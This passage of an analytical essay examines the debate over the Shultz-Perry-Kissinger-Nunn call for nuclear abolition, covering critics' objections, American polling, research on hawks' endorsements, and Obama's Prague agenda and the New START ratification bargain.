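Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, replied from a project on abolition at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. He argued that a few bombs would not win a war, because they destroy cities and wars end when armies lose. He also thought that only the United States and Russia could realistically hide enough material, and that neither would give up its last weapon until they were on much better terms, so the world that Schelling feared would never come about.

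That is a reasonable description of how abolition would have to happen. But if trust must come first, the United States cannot do much to bring about the last stage by announcing the goal, and someone who shares Schelling's fears may fairly ask what the announcement adds to a policy of reducing weapons and improving relations.

Sagan's reply is better because it doesn't depend on everyone getting along. Today a government with a large arsenal may feel it can live with a nuclear North Korea. In a disarmed world a handful of hidden bombs would threaten every great power, so all of them would have stronger reasons to punish a cheat. Each would also know that if it rushed to rebuild, its rivals would do the same. Sagan accepted that governments would still be tempted to leave enforcement to one another. Michael Quinlan, the British defence official and strategist, thought relying on such restraint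 required a "worldwide and long-sighted wisdom" that nobody should count on. Sagan answered that a world of many nuclear arsenals requires the same wisdom, and that the consequences of lacking it there are worse.

### Were the steps themselves safe?

Most critics approved of the near-term steps or didn't criticize them, but Schelling had doubts about the first, giving leaders more time before a launch. Some specialists proposed doing this by storing warheads away from their missiles. He pointed out that an enemy could then disable a missile by destroying the missile, the warhead, or the road between them. If the warheads sat together in a few depots, a few bombs might destroy them all. In a crisis, each side would also see the other hurrying to reassemble its weapons and might take this for preparation to attack. He wrote that American planners had taken a couple of decades to get that kind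 of vulnerability under control, and he didn't want the lesson lost.

The four had not asked for warheads to be kept in distant storage, and Schelling thought that some measures to reduce alert made obvious sense. Still, his point applies to any delay that an enemy could exploit, including the physical barriers that the four suggested in 2008. The extra minutes would help against a false alarm but could hurt in a real attack. The size of each effect depends on details that the articles leave out.

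Tertrais thought that even the vision of abolition could cause accidents, because young scientists and officers would avoid a profession their government had promised to abolish, and legislators would stop funding it. He cited the American bomber crew that mistakenly flew nuclear-armed cruise missiles across the country in 2007. The four had used the same flight in their 2008 article as proof that nobody can make nuclear weapons perfectly safe. But the mistake happened under George W. Bush, whose government had no plans for abolition, so a promise to disarm can't have caused it.

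### A hearing or agreement?

These critics disputed the proposals without dismissing the men who made them. Sokolski and Schmitt described the four as "hardly woolly-headed pacifists", but disputed their claim to Reagan's legacy on the grounds that Reagan would never have signed a treaty he could not verify. Jack David, a senior fellow at the conservative Hudson Institute, complained in *The Dangerous Fantasy of a Nuclear-Free World*, a Wall Street Journal commentary, that "otherwise responsible people" had turned a hope into a serious policy prescription. He would probably not have described peace campaigners that way. Robbins reported in *Thinking the Unthinkable* that Schlesinger had blamed Reagan's performance at Reykjavik in 1986 on "casual utopianism" and poor preparation, and remarked that none of the four was casual about anything.

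Some critics did not engage with the argument. The Carnegie Endowment (2009), a Washington research institute, objected that Senator Jon Kyl and Richard Perle, the Pentagon hawk at Reykjavik, had attacked claims that supporters of abolition did not make. Sagan noted that another commentator had denounced a plan for unilateral disarmament that nobody had proposed. But serious critics and supporters read one another's work. Tertrais, in *Advancing the Disarmament Debate*, praised Perkovich and Acton for facing the hardest strategic problems, which he said earlier advocates had usually dismissed.

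Credentials could not settle the debate, because the critics had them too. Brown and Schlesinger, like Perry, had been defense secretaries, and Deutch had run the CIA. Frank Miller, a former Pentagon official quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2010), thought the problem was human nature, not the weapons, a view that the four's experience was unlikely to change.

Clear conversions are hard to find. Carlucci may be one, but the 2008 article doesn't give his reasons. Schelling suspected that some leaders of the movement valued abolition only as a way to get deep cuts and appear to keep the treaty's promise. Much of the sharpest criticism came after Obama's speech in Prague, from Schlesinger, Kyl and Perle in the summer of 2009 and from Tertrais the following spring. Before that, sceptics may have seen little point in arguing against a goal that no president was about to adopt.

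*Ghost Dance at the Apocalypse*, published in the Air Force Association's *Air & Space Forces Magazine*, called the 2007 article "stunning" and its signatories "truly surprising critics" of deterrence, but defended deterrence as it would have against any other critics. It cited forty-five years in which Washington and Moscow had treated each other with extreme caution.

By 2010 the four had also become unexpected advocates for a cause their critics supported. When they asked for more money for the weapons laboratories, the conservative commentator who had called their goal unrealistic welcomed their support, since no one could accuse them of being too fond of nuclear weapons. He hoped Obama would listen to them on this as eagerly as he had on abolition.

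## Did their security credentials change public opinion?

Most Americans wanted a world without nuclear weapons before the four called for one. In an Associated Press/Ipsos poll of 1,000 adults in March 2005, almost two years before the first article, 66 percent said that no country should be allowed to have nuclear weapons (Ipsos, 2005). Later polls show no sign that the four's appeal raised support for the goal.

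### The same question in 2005, 2010 and 2020

The Associated Press asked again in November 2010, in a poll with GfK, after the four had published three joint articles and Obama had endorsed abolition in Prague. *Arms Control / Weapons of Mass Destruction / Missile Defense*, an online compilation of American polls, gives the wording and results for both years. People chose among four statements about who should be allowed to have nuclear weapons: no countries, only the United States and its allies, only the countries that already had them, or any country able to develop them. In 2010, 62 percent chose "no countries", four points fewer than in 2005. The margin of error on the difference is about five points, so the drop may be chance.

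In July 2020 the Chicago Council on Global Affairs surveyed 2,111 adults and again found that 66 percent thought no country should be allowed to have nuclear weapons. Kafura (2020), in *Americans Want a Nuclear-Free World*, reports that majorities of Democrats (78 percent), independents (64 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) held this view, and describes it as consistent over fifteen years.

The articles might still have had an effect, either by offsetting a fall in support that North Korea's nuclear tests would otherwise have caused or by raising support for a few months between polls. But none of the three polls asked whether people had heard of the four, so even a clear rise would have been hard to credit to them. Obama's speech, which far more people saw, would have been the more obvious cause.

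Polls taken soon after the first article found high support, but their questions were new, so there are no earlier answers to compare. In July and August 2007 the firm Angus Reid surveyed 6,000 adults in the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Israel. The Simons Foundation's *2007 Global Public Opinion Poll on Attitudes Towards Nuclear Weapons* reports overwhelming support for eliminating nuclear weapons or reducing their number, a result that combines abolitionists with supporters of arms control. A poll of Americans and Russians that November included a separate question on elimination. It was published by CISSM (2007), a University of Maryland research centre, with money from three foundations. Large majorities in both countries favoured an agreement among all countries to eliminate the weapons, according to the arms control blog Nukes of Hazard (2007).

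The largest of these polls, published in December 2008, surveyed 19,142 people in 21 countries, according to Ploughshares Fund's *Worldwide public opinion favors eliminating nuclear weapons*. Respondents considered a proposal that would require every nuclear country to eliminate its weapons on a timetable and all other countries to refrain from developing them. Monitors would check every country, including the respondent's own. Support ranged from 62 to 93 percent in twenty of the countries, according to *Publics around the World Favor International Agreement To Eliminate All Nuclear Weapons* (2008). Pakistan was the exception, with 46 percent in favour and 41 percent against.

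In 2008, 77 percent of Americans favoured eliminating all nuclear weapons, but they were less enthusiastic than their allies. *World Publics on Eliminating All Nuclear Weapons* (2008) shows 39 percent of Americans strongly in favour, against 55 percent of the British and 58 percent of the French. American support had been 66 percent in 2005, but the increase probably reflects a change in the question, since respondents in 2008 were told that other countries would disarm too and that monitors would catch cheats.

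| American poll | Sample | What people chose between | Share for elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP and Ipsos, March 2005 | 1,000 | Four statements about which countries should be allowed the weapons | 66% |
| WorldPublicOpinion.org, published December 2008 | American part of a 21-country poll | Favouring or opposing an agreement with a timetable and monitoring | 77% |
| CNN and Opinion Research, April 2010 | 1,008 | Eliminating all nuclear arms, or leaving a few major countries with enough to deter attack | 50% |
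| AP and GfK, November 2010 | 1,000 | The same four statements as in 2005 | 62% |
| Chicago Council, July 2020 | 2,111 | Whether any country should be allowed the weapons, and which | 66% |

### How firm the support was

The CNN poll of April 2010 is the most discouraging for abolitionists. Respondents chose between eliminating all nuclear arms and letting a few major countries, including the United States, keep enough that nobody would dare attack them. With deterrence described in those terms, Americans split 50 to 49. Only 25 percent agreed that total elimination was possible, while 74 percent disagreed. The four had argued that their steps would make the goal look realistic, but three years later most of the public still liked the goal and thought it was impossible. No earlier poll in the compilation asked about feasibility, so the share who thought it possible may have been even lower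 before 2007.

Support for individual steps could also weaken once people heard objections. In an NBC and Wall Street Journal poll in October 1999, just after the Senate rejected the test ban treaty, 46 percent of Americans disapproved of the vote and 28 percent approved. When the interviewers then read out one argument from each side, 44 percent agreed more with the treaty's supporters and 43 percent with its opponents. The two questions differed, but the near-tie suggests that many people had no settled view.

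Earlier treaties had not lacked public support either. In June 1979, the month Carter signed SALT II, 77 percent of Americans told CBS they favoured an agreement between Washington and Moscow to limit nuclear weapons. The Senate never voted on the treaty. When CBS asked again in late 2010, after the Cold War had ended, support was five points higher, at 82 percent.

Few people followed the subject closely. A Pew survey in December 2010 found that 83 percent of Americans had heard little or nothing about New START, a treaty the Senate was about to vote on (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018, *The Ratification Premium*). Presumably even fewer knew about an opinion article published in a financial newspaper three years earlier.

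Officials can turn people against a particular disarmament treaty. Since 2017 the American government has tried to discredit the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids its members to possess nuclear weapons. In *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022) tested the effects of the government's criticisms and of information about other people's views in a national survey experiment with 1,219 Americans. Both could increase opposition to the treaty and its ban on possession, and official arguments that the treaty would harm security or had institutional flaws were the most effective. But none of the messages did much to change people's opposition to nuclear weapons. Daarstad, Park and Balogh reanalysed the data and reproduced the main finding. They also found that security arguments had more effect on women and institutional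 arguments had more effect on men.

Herzog and colleagues tested messages against disarmament, and messages in favour may work differently. If they work the same way, officials can change opinions of a specific proposal more easily than opinions of nuclear weapons. In that case, the four had their best chance of influencing the public on the steps they proposed, but their critics, several of whom had held the same offices, had an equal chance of turning the public against those steps.

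### Why a hawk's endorsement might carry more weight

*To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien, 2025) sets out the usual argument for a hawk's advantage, which starts from the fact that voters know less about foreign affairs than leaders do. A leader has classified reports and expert advisers, and voters have to guess from his behaviour what he has learned from them. A dove's proposal to cooperate with a rival tells voters little because he would probably make it whatever he had learned, and the same is true of a peace campaigner's call for abolition. A hawk's proposal suggests that he has seen good reasons to cooperate.

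An example with invented numbers shows how much more a hawk's support for a treaty could persuade a voter than a dove's. Suppose that 100 of 200 proposed treaties are good, meaning that they would leave the country safer, and the voter cannot tell which. If a dove backs 90 of the good treaties and 70 of the bad ones, a treaty with the dove's support has a 56 percent chance of being good (90 out of 160). If a hawk backs 60 of the good treaties and only 10 of the bad ones, a treaty with the hawk's support has an 86 percent chance of being good (60 out of 70).

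More invented endorsers help to separate hawkishness from security credentials:

| Endorser (all numbers invented) | Good treaties backed | Bad treaties backed | Chance the treaty is good, given the endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | 90% | 70% | 56% |
| Hawk | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| Well-informed moderate | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Hawkish columnist who can't tell good treaties from bad | 20% | 20% | 50% |
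| Hawk who may, at even odds, have turned into a dove | 75% | 40% | 65% |

The columnist opposes four treaties in five, so his support would be surprising, but it would not change the voter's view of the treaty. A surprising endorsement is informative only if the person can tell good treaties from bad, which a record in senior office is supposed to show. The moderate's support is slightly stronger evidence than the hawk's because he rejects just as many bad treaties and fewer good ones. On these numbers, the weight of an endorsement depends on a record of refusing bad deals, which Nunn or Perry could offer without having been especially hawkish.

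The last row shows why it matters whether a hawk has changed sides. If listeners think Kissinger has become a dove, his support counts for no more than any other dove's. If they can't tell, it counts for more than a dove's but less than a hawk's.

The gain also depends on what the listener thought beforehand. If someone gave the treaty a 10 percent chance of being good, the hawk's support raises that to 40 percent and the dove's to about 12. If they were already 90 percent sure, the hawk raises it to 98 and the dove to 92. Most Americans already favoured abolition, so even a perfectly credible hawk had little room to increase support for the goal, but much more room to persuade people it was achievable.

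The four signatures count for less if the signers influenced one another. If two hawks made up their minds separately, their signatures would raise the chance that they are right about abolition from 50 percent to 97. If one of them signs whatever his friend signs, the chance rises only to 86 percent, the same as with one signature. Kissinger told Taubman that he might not have gone so far alone, which makes his signature weaker evidence about abolition than it appeared.

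### Peace gestures by hawks and doves

Survey experiments can test whether people respond this way. Unlike the Senate's 1988 vote on the INF Treaty, they can keep a treaty's terms the same and change only the president.

The best-known test is Mattes and Weeks's *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), whose design they describe in *Trump wants a deal with the Taliban* (Good Authority, 2020). In April and May 2017, YouGov surveyed 1,200 American adults, matched to the population by age, sex, race and education. Each respondent read about an imaginary president in 2027, randomly described as a hawk or a dove and, separately, as a Republican or a Democrat. He faced a tense dispute with China in the Arctic. Half the respondents read that he had withdrawn American troops and cancelled military exercises there, and the other half that he had left things as they were. They then said whether they approved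 of how he was doing his job.

People disliked the peace gesture whoever made it. Compared with doing nothing, it increased disapproval of a dove by 35.4 percentage points and of a hawk by 12. That difference of about 23 points is large for a survey experiment. Respondents then learned how China had reacted. If China took advantage of the gesture, both presidents lost approval, the dove much more so. If China responded in a friendly way, the hawk's approval rose, but the dove still lost approval even though the policy had worked.

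Mattes and Weeks found two reasons for the gap. Respondents were more confident that conciliation was in the national interest when a hawk chose it, which is the reasoning in the worked example. They were also more likely to see a hawk who made peace as a moderate, and they liked moderates. This second reason would help a hawk even if everyone had the same information as the president.

It may also matter that voters associate hawkishness with strength. Friedman (2022) found in national election surveys that candidates with hawkish foreign policies gained votes because people saw them as stronger leaders, not because they saw them as more decent or compassionate. His preregistered experiment confirmed the link between hawkish positions and perceived strength. Friedman calls this a hawk's advantage too, but he means the benefit of being hawkish, and a hawk who calls for restraint may lose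 some of it.

Evidence from real leaders gives less support to the idea that hawks have an advantage. *The Dove's Advantage*, a student thesis by Gillespie, compared the approval ratings of 128 national leaders in 31 countries between 1975 and 2018. Leaders of every ideology gained support as they became more willing to compromise, and hawks who moved away from aggressive positions got no extra support for it. But leaders choose when to compromise, and probably do so when they expect the public to like it. If doves made peace only when it was safe, that would hide a hawk's advantage. The imaginary president in 2027 had no such choice, so the experiment is better evidence of what would happen to a dove who tried something unpopular.

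The advantage also seems to apply mainly at home. In November 2019 Mattes and Weeks surveyed 1,455 people in the United States and found them more suspicious of reconciliation when the foreign leader was a hawk, because they doubted that his country would keep its word. Goldfien argues that doves are the better peacemakers in countries where voters can't remove the leader, and that Reagan needed a dove like Gorbachev to negotiate with. The four were asking every nuclear state to disarm, and the record that reassured Americans may have both helped and hurt their case in Moscow or Beijing.

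### What a dove has to pay

Treaties also have to get through the Senate, and Kreps, Saunders and Schultz studied that problem with a mathematical model and historical cases. People who discuss the hawk's advantage often cite their work alongside the experiments, but it contains no survey experiment. They agree that doves have a credibility problem, but argue that doves can pay to overcome it.

In the model, each politician values military effort by the formula (1 − m) + g × m/(m + f). Here m is the share of the country's resources that goes to the military, f is the rival's share, and g is how much the politician cares about winning disputes abroad compared with spending at home. A hawk has a high g. The president knows whether the rival will keep its side of a treaty, and most senators don't. A president with a very low g would like to cut the military even if the rival cheats, so senators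 can't infer from his signature that the treaty is safe. A president with a very high g signs nothing. Presidents between these extremes, including moderate doves, would sign only if the rival could be trusted, so senators can rely on their signatures. The president therefore doesn't have to be much of a hawk to convince the Senate, as with the moderate in the worked example.

A dovish president who isn't credible needs the endorsement of a senator who specialises in defence and knows the facts. Such senators tend to be more hawkish than their colleagues and can ask for something in return, usually more military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover. In the model, the endorsement still carries information even though the president made concessions to get it, because the senator would demand more for backing a dangerous treaty, and other senators can see what the president conceded. Kreps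 and colleagues call these extra concessions the ratification premium. They suggest that Nixon's Democratic opponent in 1968, Hubert Humphrey, could also have gone to China but would have had to concede more.

They test this on two pairs of treaties. Nixon had no trouble getting SALT I approved, while Carter came close to winning approval of SALT II in exchange for higher defence spending, until a series of crises made the concessions he needed to offer too great. George W. Bush's 2002 treaty on long-range weapons passed the Senate by 94 votes to none, while Obama won approval for New START by agreeing to a major modernisation of the arsenal.

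Their list of major arms control treaties with Moscow since 1945 fits the pattern. Republican presidents signed nine, and all nine passed with at least 87 votes. Democratic presidents signed six. The Senate approved four of those, rejected the test ban and never voted on SALT II. But with so few treaties, the difference in success rates is not statistically significant, and party explains much of the pattern. Each treaty that reached a vote had the support of at least 83 percent of voting Democratic senators, whichever party's president signed it. At least 88 percent of voting Republicans supported each treaty signed by a Republican president, but 32 percent supported New START and 7 percent supported the test ban, both signed by Democrats.

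A sceptic can say that Republican senators were backing their own presidents and that hawkishness had little to do with it. Kreps and colleagues concede that hawkish and partisan senators behave the same way in their model, so we can't tell them apart from voting records. This is a reason to think the four's mixed party membership mattered at least as much as their Cold War records.

### Generals and experts

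Retired officials resemble expert endorsers more than presidents, and some research has found that such endorsers have modest effects on public opinion. In the summer of 2012, Golby, Dropp and Feaver surveyed 5,500 American adults about using military force abroad, telling some of them what senior military leaders thought. Hearing that the military opposed an intervention cut support by 7 percentage points, and hearing that it was in favour raised support by 3, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2013). Republicans responded most. After later experiments with nearly 12,000 interviews, Golby, Feaver and Dropp (2018) concluded in *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force* that senior officers could "nudge" public attitudes under certain conditions.

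The surveys did not test whether military opposition had the larger effect because many people expect generals to favour force, an advantage that hawks would share. People might respond more to any expert's warning than to his approval. The officers were also speaking as serving commanders about operations they might have to carry out, and a retired secretary of state has no such direct claim to know the answer on nuclear abolition.

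Which experts can persuade people also depends on how divided the parties already are on the subject. Guisinger and Saunders (2016), in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, ran nine survey experiments on subjects such as the rise of China, climate change and the use of force. On the least divided subjects, a message from any expert could change opinions, even if the expert was unnamed or from the other party. On the most divided ones, only messages attributed to a party had an effect. Abolition seems to lie in between. Majorities of both parties supported it in 2020, but support was 24 points higher among Democrats. A bipartisan group with security credentials was well suited to such a subject, at least as long as neither party made opposing abolition a test of loyalty.

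### From experiments to the four

None of these studies showed the public a retired official's call for abolition. Mattes and Weeks measured approval of a president and found, among other things, that voters spared a hawk the punishment they gave a dove. The four held no office and faced no election, so voters had little way to punish them in the first place. The president in the experiment also took a concrete step whose risks respondents could picture. The four asked for a distant goal with no date, which is easier both to agree with and to ignore.

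The experiments measured people's reactions within minutes of reading a description of the messenger. They can't show whether an opinion lasts a month, let alone the six years between the first joint article and the last. During those years, Brown, Deutch and Schlesinger argued against the four in the same newspaper. Outside a survey, people also have to notice the messenger and know who he is. Many would have known Kissinger, but probably few remembered Perry's missile programmes or Nunn's work on NATO's conventional forces.

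Most people would have known the four only by the press description, "Cold War hawks", which was flattering even if it fitted some of them badly. In a YouGov wording experiment, 45 percent of Americans said they believed in using military force rarely, but only 38 percent did so when the question used the word "dove". Many Americans, especially men and Republicans, like to think of themselves as hawks without holding very hawkish views. A former official who is called a hawk but argues for restraint may appeal strongly to them, though none of these studies tested this.

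The four were mainly trying to reach officials and security experts, and the theory predicts that being a hawk is less of an advantage with that audience. A hawk's support is informative because he knows more than his audience. Goldfien points out that this stops working when the audience is also experienced and well informed, which is why he thinks hawks have no special ability to persuade a dictator's inner circle. The same should apply to Brown and Schlesinger, who had run the Pentagon and could judge abolition for themselves. Most senators, however, are not defence specialists and look to colleagues and former officials who are. If the credentials of the four changed any minds that mattered, those minds most likely belonged to senators deciding whether a treaty was safe.

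## What policy followed, and how much of it was due to the four?

In a speech in Prague on 5 April 2009, President Barack Obama committed the United States to seeking "the peace and security of a world without nuclear weapons" (Obama 2009, *Remarks in Prague, Czech Republic*). He thought this might not happen in his lifetime, and he promised to keep an arsenal that could deter any adversary for as long as the weapons existed. No president had publicly set the goal for more than twenty years, according to Physics Today's *Obama aiming for a nuclear-weapons-free world* (2009).

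Most of the promises that followed came from the same agenda as the eight steps of 2007. Obama said he would negotiate a new treaty with Russia that year and then bring the other nuclear states into further cuts. He would "immediately and aggressively" seek ratification of the test ban, propose a treaty to end production of bomb material, support an international reserve of reactor fuel, and secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. He left out longer warning times and the elimination of short-range weapons. He was firmer than the four on cheating, asking for "real and immediate consequences" for countries that broke the Non-Proliferation Treaty's rules, but like them he didn't say what those consequences would be.

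Obama did not mention the four in Prague, or at the UN General Assembly that September. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation found this puzzling, because naming them could have protected him against attacks from the right.

Obama did name the four at home, when he received them in the Oval Office on 19 May. In *Remarks Following a Meeting on the United States Nonproliferation Policy*, Obama (2009) told reporters that they had "helped inspire policies of this administration", and that nobody would accuse them of being dreamers. This is the most direct evidence that the articles affected policy, but presidents tend to praise their guests, and he had political reasons to be seen with the four. According to BondGraham, in *California's Nuclear Nexus*, Senator John Kerry had urged him to appear with them in the White House Rose Garden so that Americans could see "the face of a new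 consensus". A hostile writer for Common Dreams (2009) thought Obama had invited them for "political reinforcement". Shultz, speaking for the group, endorsed both the goal of abolition and the promise to keep a strong deterrent until it was reached. He also corrected the president, saying that the effort was nonpartisan, not merely bipartisan.

### The Security Council, the posture review and the summits

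On 24 September 2009 Obama chaired a meeting of the UN Security Council that the four attended. The Council voted 15 to 0 for Resolution 1887, whose opening lines commit the Council to creating the conditions for a world without nuclear weapons. In his remarks, transcribed in the White House's *President Obama at UN Security Council Summit* (2009), Obama cited the four as proof that the goal had brought Democrats and Republicans together, then quoted Reagan.

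The UN Security Council (2009) called on governments to ratify the test ban, negotiate an end to the production of bomb material, use as little highly enriched uranium as possible in civilian work, and secure their nuclear material within four years, but it set no penalty for failing to do so. Harvey pointed out in *Nuclear Arms Resolution Passed at UN Summit* that the test ban could not take effect until 44 named countries had ratified it, and nine of them, including the United States, had not. Procedural disputes in Geneva had already stalled the talks on bomb material. According to an analysis published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Nunn's own charity, the resolution clearly did more for non-proliferation than for disarmament. The four welcomed the American leadership in a short *Statement by George Shultz, William Perry, Henry Kissinger and Sam Nunn* (Shultz, Perry and colleagues,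 2009).

The Federation of American Scientists' *Next Obama Speech* raised the concern that Obama's message was clearer in Prague and New York than in Washington, where officials were about to write the nuclear posture review, which sets out what an administration's nuclear weapons are for. The review came out in April 2010 and ruled out nuclear attacks on any non-nuclear state that was meeting its obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Physics Today's *Obama's nuclear weapons agenda is on multiple rapid tracks*. Obama did not promise that the weapons were only for deterring nuclear attack.

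He also held the summit he had promised in Prague, bringing 47 governments to Washington that April to discuss the security of nuclear material. Three more summits followed, in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016. Governments brought specific pledges and had to report on them at the next summit. Ukraine, for example, promised in 2010 to give up all its highly enriched uranium and had shipped the last of it to Russia by March 2012. The summits missed the four-year target, and Russia refused to attend the last one, but they led to more practical changes than the Security Council's resolution did.

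### What New START cost

Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and gave them seven years to comply. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Approves New START* puts the new warhead limit about 30 percent below the old one. The treaty also restored the inspections that had lapsed when the 1991 START treaty expired in December 2009.

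The cuts were smaller than they looked on paper. When the two governments first published their numbers under the treaty, Russia declared 1,537 deployed warheads and 521 deployed missiles and bombers, which was already below both limits, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New START Aggregate Numbers Released*. The United States had to make some cuts, and in return it mainly got information about the Russian force.

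Ratification needed 67 votes if every senator was present. With 56 Democrats and two independents in favour, Obama had to win nine Republican votes. He tried hardest to persuade Jon Kyl of Arizona, the second-ranking Republican, who had led the defeat of the test ban in 1999 and attacked abolition in 2009. Kyl said his position would depend on the budget for the weapons laboratories and plants.

In May 2010 the administration offered $80 billion over ten years, according to a fact sheet in Air & Space Forces Magazine. That was about $10 billion more than it had planned. By the end of the year the figure was $85 billion, and Reif, an analyst who followed the budget, counts another $100 billion for new submarines, bombers and missiles over the same ten years. The next plan, for 2012 to 2021, raised the two amounts to $88 billion and $125.8 billion, according to the Center for Arms Control and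 Non-Proliferation.

The money did not win Kyl over. On 16 November, two weeks after Republicans had gained six Senate seats, he said he did not think the treaty could be finished that year. If the vote was delayed until 2011, the committee would have to approve the treaty again and there would be more Republicans to persuade. Obama decided to go ahead without Kyl, and on 18 November he appeared before reporters with Republican former officials including Kissinger, James Baker and Brent Scowcroft.

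Shultz and Nunn had already written to the Senate in July asking it to approve the treaty "as early as is feasible", according to the Arms Control Association's *Why New START is Essential to U.S. National Security*. On 2 December Kissinger, Shultz and three other former secretaries of state published *The Republican Case for Ratifying New START* in The Washington Post. Between them the five had served the last five Republican presidents. They argued that the treaty would restore inspections and leave missile defence alone, and that the administration had agreed to renew the weapons plants. They gave Kyl much of the credit for the last $14 billion.

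The five said nothing about abolition. They wrote that the country needed "a strong and reliable nuclear force" and presented the treaty as a modest continuation of what Nixon, Reagan and both Bushes had done. They also declined to say when the Senate should vote, which Obama and Kyl were fighting over. Kissinger and Shultz were helping the treaty as Republicans who had held high office, and a senator could accept their advice while thinking the 2007 article was foolish. The White House eventually won the support of every surviving Republican secretary of state, according to The Washington Times (2010), although Condoleezza Rice would have preferred to wait for the next Congress.

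The last few Republican votes followed statements from people other than the four. On 18 December Obama wrote to the Senate's Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, to reassure him about missile defence. Two days later Kerry released a letter supporting the treaty from Admiral Michael Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the next morning Defense Secretary Robert Gates, whom Bush had appointed, urged the Senate to vote that week. Lamar Alexander, the third-ranking Republican, then announced his support, citing the $85 billion plan as one of his reasons. Five more Republicans followed within hours.

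The Senate approved New START on 22 December by 71 votes to 26, with 13 Republicans in favour. *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010), in the Congressional Record, lists the names. Seven supporters switching sides would have defeated the treaty, compared with 28 for the INF Treaty in 1988. Kyl voted against it after getting the money he wanted. John McCain had supported a world free of nuclear weapons as a presidential candidate in 2008, but that did not commit him to backing the treaty. He voted against it even though the Senate had just accepted his amendment on missile defence.

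The senators attached binding conditions. Before the treaty could take effect, the president had to certify that he intended to modernise or replace all three parts of the nuclear force (the bombers and their cruise missiles, the land-based missiles, and the submarines and their missiles). He also had to certify that he would speed up the design of two new buildings for handling plutonium and uranium, and seek talks with Russia on short-range weapons within a year. If Congress later provided less money than the ten-year plan required, he had to report within 60 days on whether staying in the treaty still served the national interest. Russia's parliament approved the treaty in January 2011 (Woolf, 2011, *The New START Treaty*), and it took effect on 5 February.

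### Did the appeal give cover to new weapons?

Two critics on the left had expected a bargain of this kind before Obama took office. In *Anti-Nuclear Nuclearism*, published by Foreign Policy In Focus, the sociologist Darwin BondGraham and the writer Will Parrish argued that the United States was learning to protect its nuclear dominance by talking about disarmament. They thought a government that said it wanted abolition, ratified some treaties and retired some old warheads could press other countries much harder to stay disarmed. In their view, the articles by the four supplied the "fig leaf" this required, because the proposals dealt with weapons that terrorists and new nuclear states might acquire and put off America's own disarmament to the distant future.

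BondGraham and Parrish based their prediction on what happened under Bill Clinton. His administration wanted the test ban, and the laboratories could have obstructed it, so it gave them a multi-billion-dollar programme of supercomputers and lasers for studying warheads without exploding them. The Senate rejected the test ban in 1999, but the laboratories kept the programme. They suggested that Obama might win the laboratories' cooperation in the same way, by approving the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a new design that the laboratories wanted to build.

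They were wrong about the warhead, which Obama dropped in his first budget, but right about the bargain, which few people expected at the time. An anonymous commenter on a 2009 repost of *Anti-Nuclear Nuclearism* at LANL: The Rest of the Story, a blog about the Los Alamos laboratory, predicted that the new administration would make massive cuts to the weapons budget to show the world that it cared.

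BondGraham and Parrish were less fair about the articles. The four had asked for lower alert levels and substantial cuts to every arsenal, beginning with the American and Russian ones. But in January 2010, just as the administration was preparing its budget, Shultz and colleagues asked Congress for more laboratory money. Their request made it harder for Democrats to call the spending a betrayal of Obama's Prague speech.

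Defenders of the bargain have two arguments. The technical one is that spending on the laboratories and cutting the arsenal are parts of the same policy. Senators in the debate quoted Gates as saying there was "absolutely no way" to keep a credible deterrent and reduce the stockpile without either testing the weapons or modernising (Congressional Record, 2010). The four had likewise argued in 2010 that a smaller arsenal has to be more dependable.

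This is a good argument for the laboratories, but a much weaker one for replacing every bomber, submarine and land-based missile, which the Senate also demanded. A smaller arsenal doesn't require all three, and Perry later argued that the country could safely give up the land-based missiles. New START neither required nor prevented these replacements. A Senate committee noted in *Senate Executive Report 111-6* that the treaty explicitly permitted both countries to modernise their forces.

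The other, political argument is that the treaty needed Republican votes and the money was needed to win them, as the theory of the ratification premium predicts for a Democratic president. The record mostly supports this. Only a handful of Republicans had declared their support by mid-December, and Alexander and others could cite the money when they later backed the treaty. It is still hard to know whether a smaller sum would have been enough, since Kyl, who did the bargaining, never voted for the treaty.

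Nobody can show that the appeal caused the modernisation, and it probably didn't. The submarines, bombers and missiles dated from the Cold War and were wearing out, and George W. Bush's officials had already asked for a new warhead and an overhaul of the plants. A president who had never mentioned abolition would have faced the same ageing equipment and the same senators. The appeal may have reduced opposition to the spending. BondGraham complained that established peace and disarmament groups had not critically scrutinised the new coalition, and campaigners who finally had a president committed to abolition had reasons not to attack his budget.

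### What became of the eight steps

By late 2026 there had been clear progress on two of the eight steps the four proposed, the security of nuclear material and the supply of reactor fuel.

| Step proposed in 2007 | What happened |
|---|---|
| More warning and decision time | American and Russian land-based missiles stayed ready for prompt launch |
| Substantial cuts by all nuclear states | New START limits from 2011 to 2026; no later treaty |
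| Eliminate short-range weapons | No agreement; Russia announced in 2023 that it was moving some to Belarus |
| Ratify the test ban | No second Senate vote; Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 |
| Secure nuclear material everywhere | Four summits; countries holding weapons-usable material fell from 28 in 2013 to 22 by 2020 |
| Control enrichment and guarantee fuel | Fuel reserve opened in Kazakhstan in 2017; no new limits on enrichment |
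| End production of bomb material | Negotiations never began |
| Resolve regional conflicts | North Korea kept building weapons; Washington left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 |

The test ban is the most telling failure, since Obama had promised to pursue it aggressively. The day before the New START vote, Gary Samore, his arms control coordinator, said that the test ban and the treaty on bomb material were both on his agenda. But New START, which merely continued an earlier treaty, had taken an enormous amount of money and political effort and passed with six votes to spare. The test ban would have been harder to pass, and Obama never asked the Senate to vote on it.

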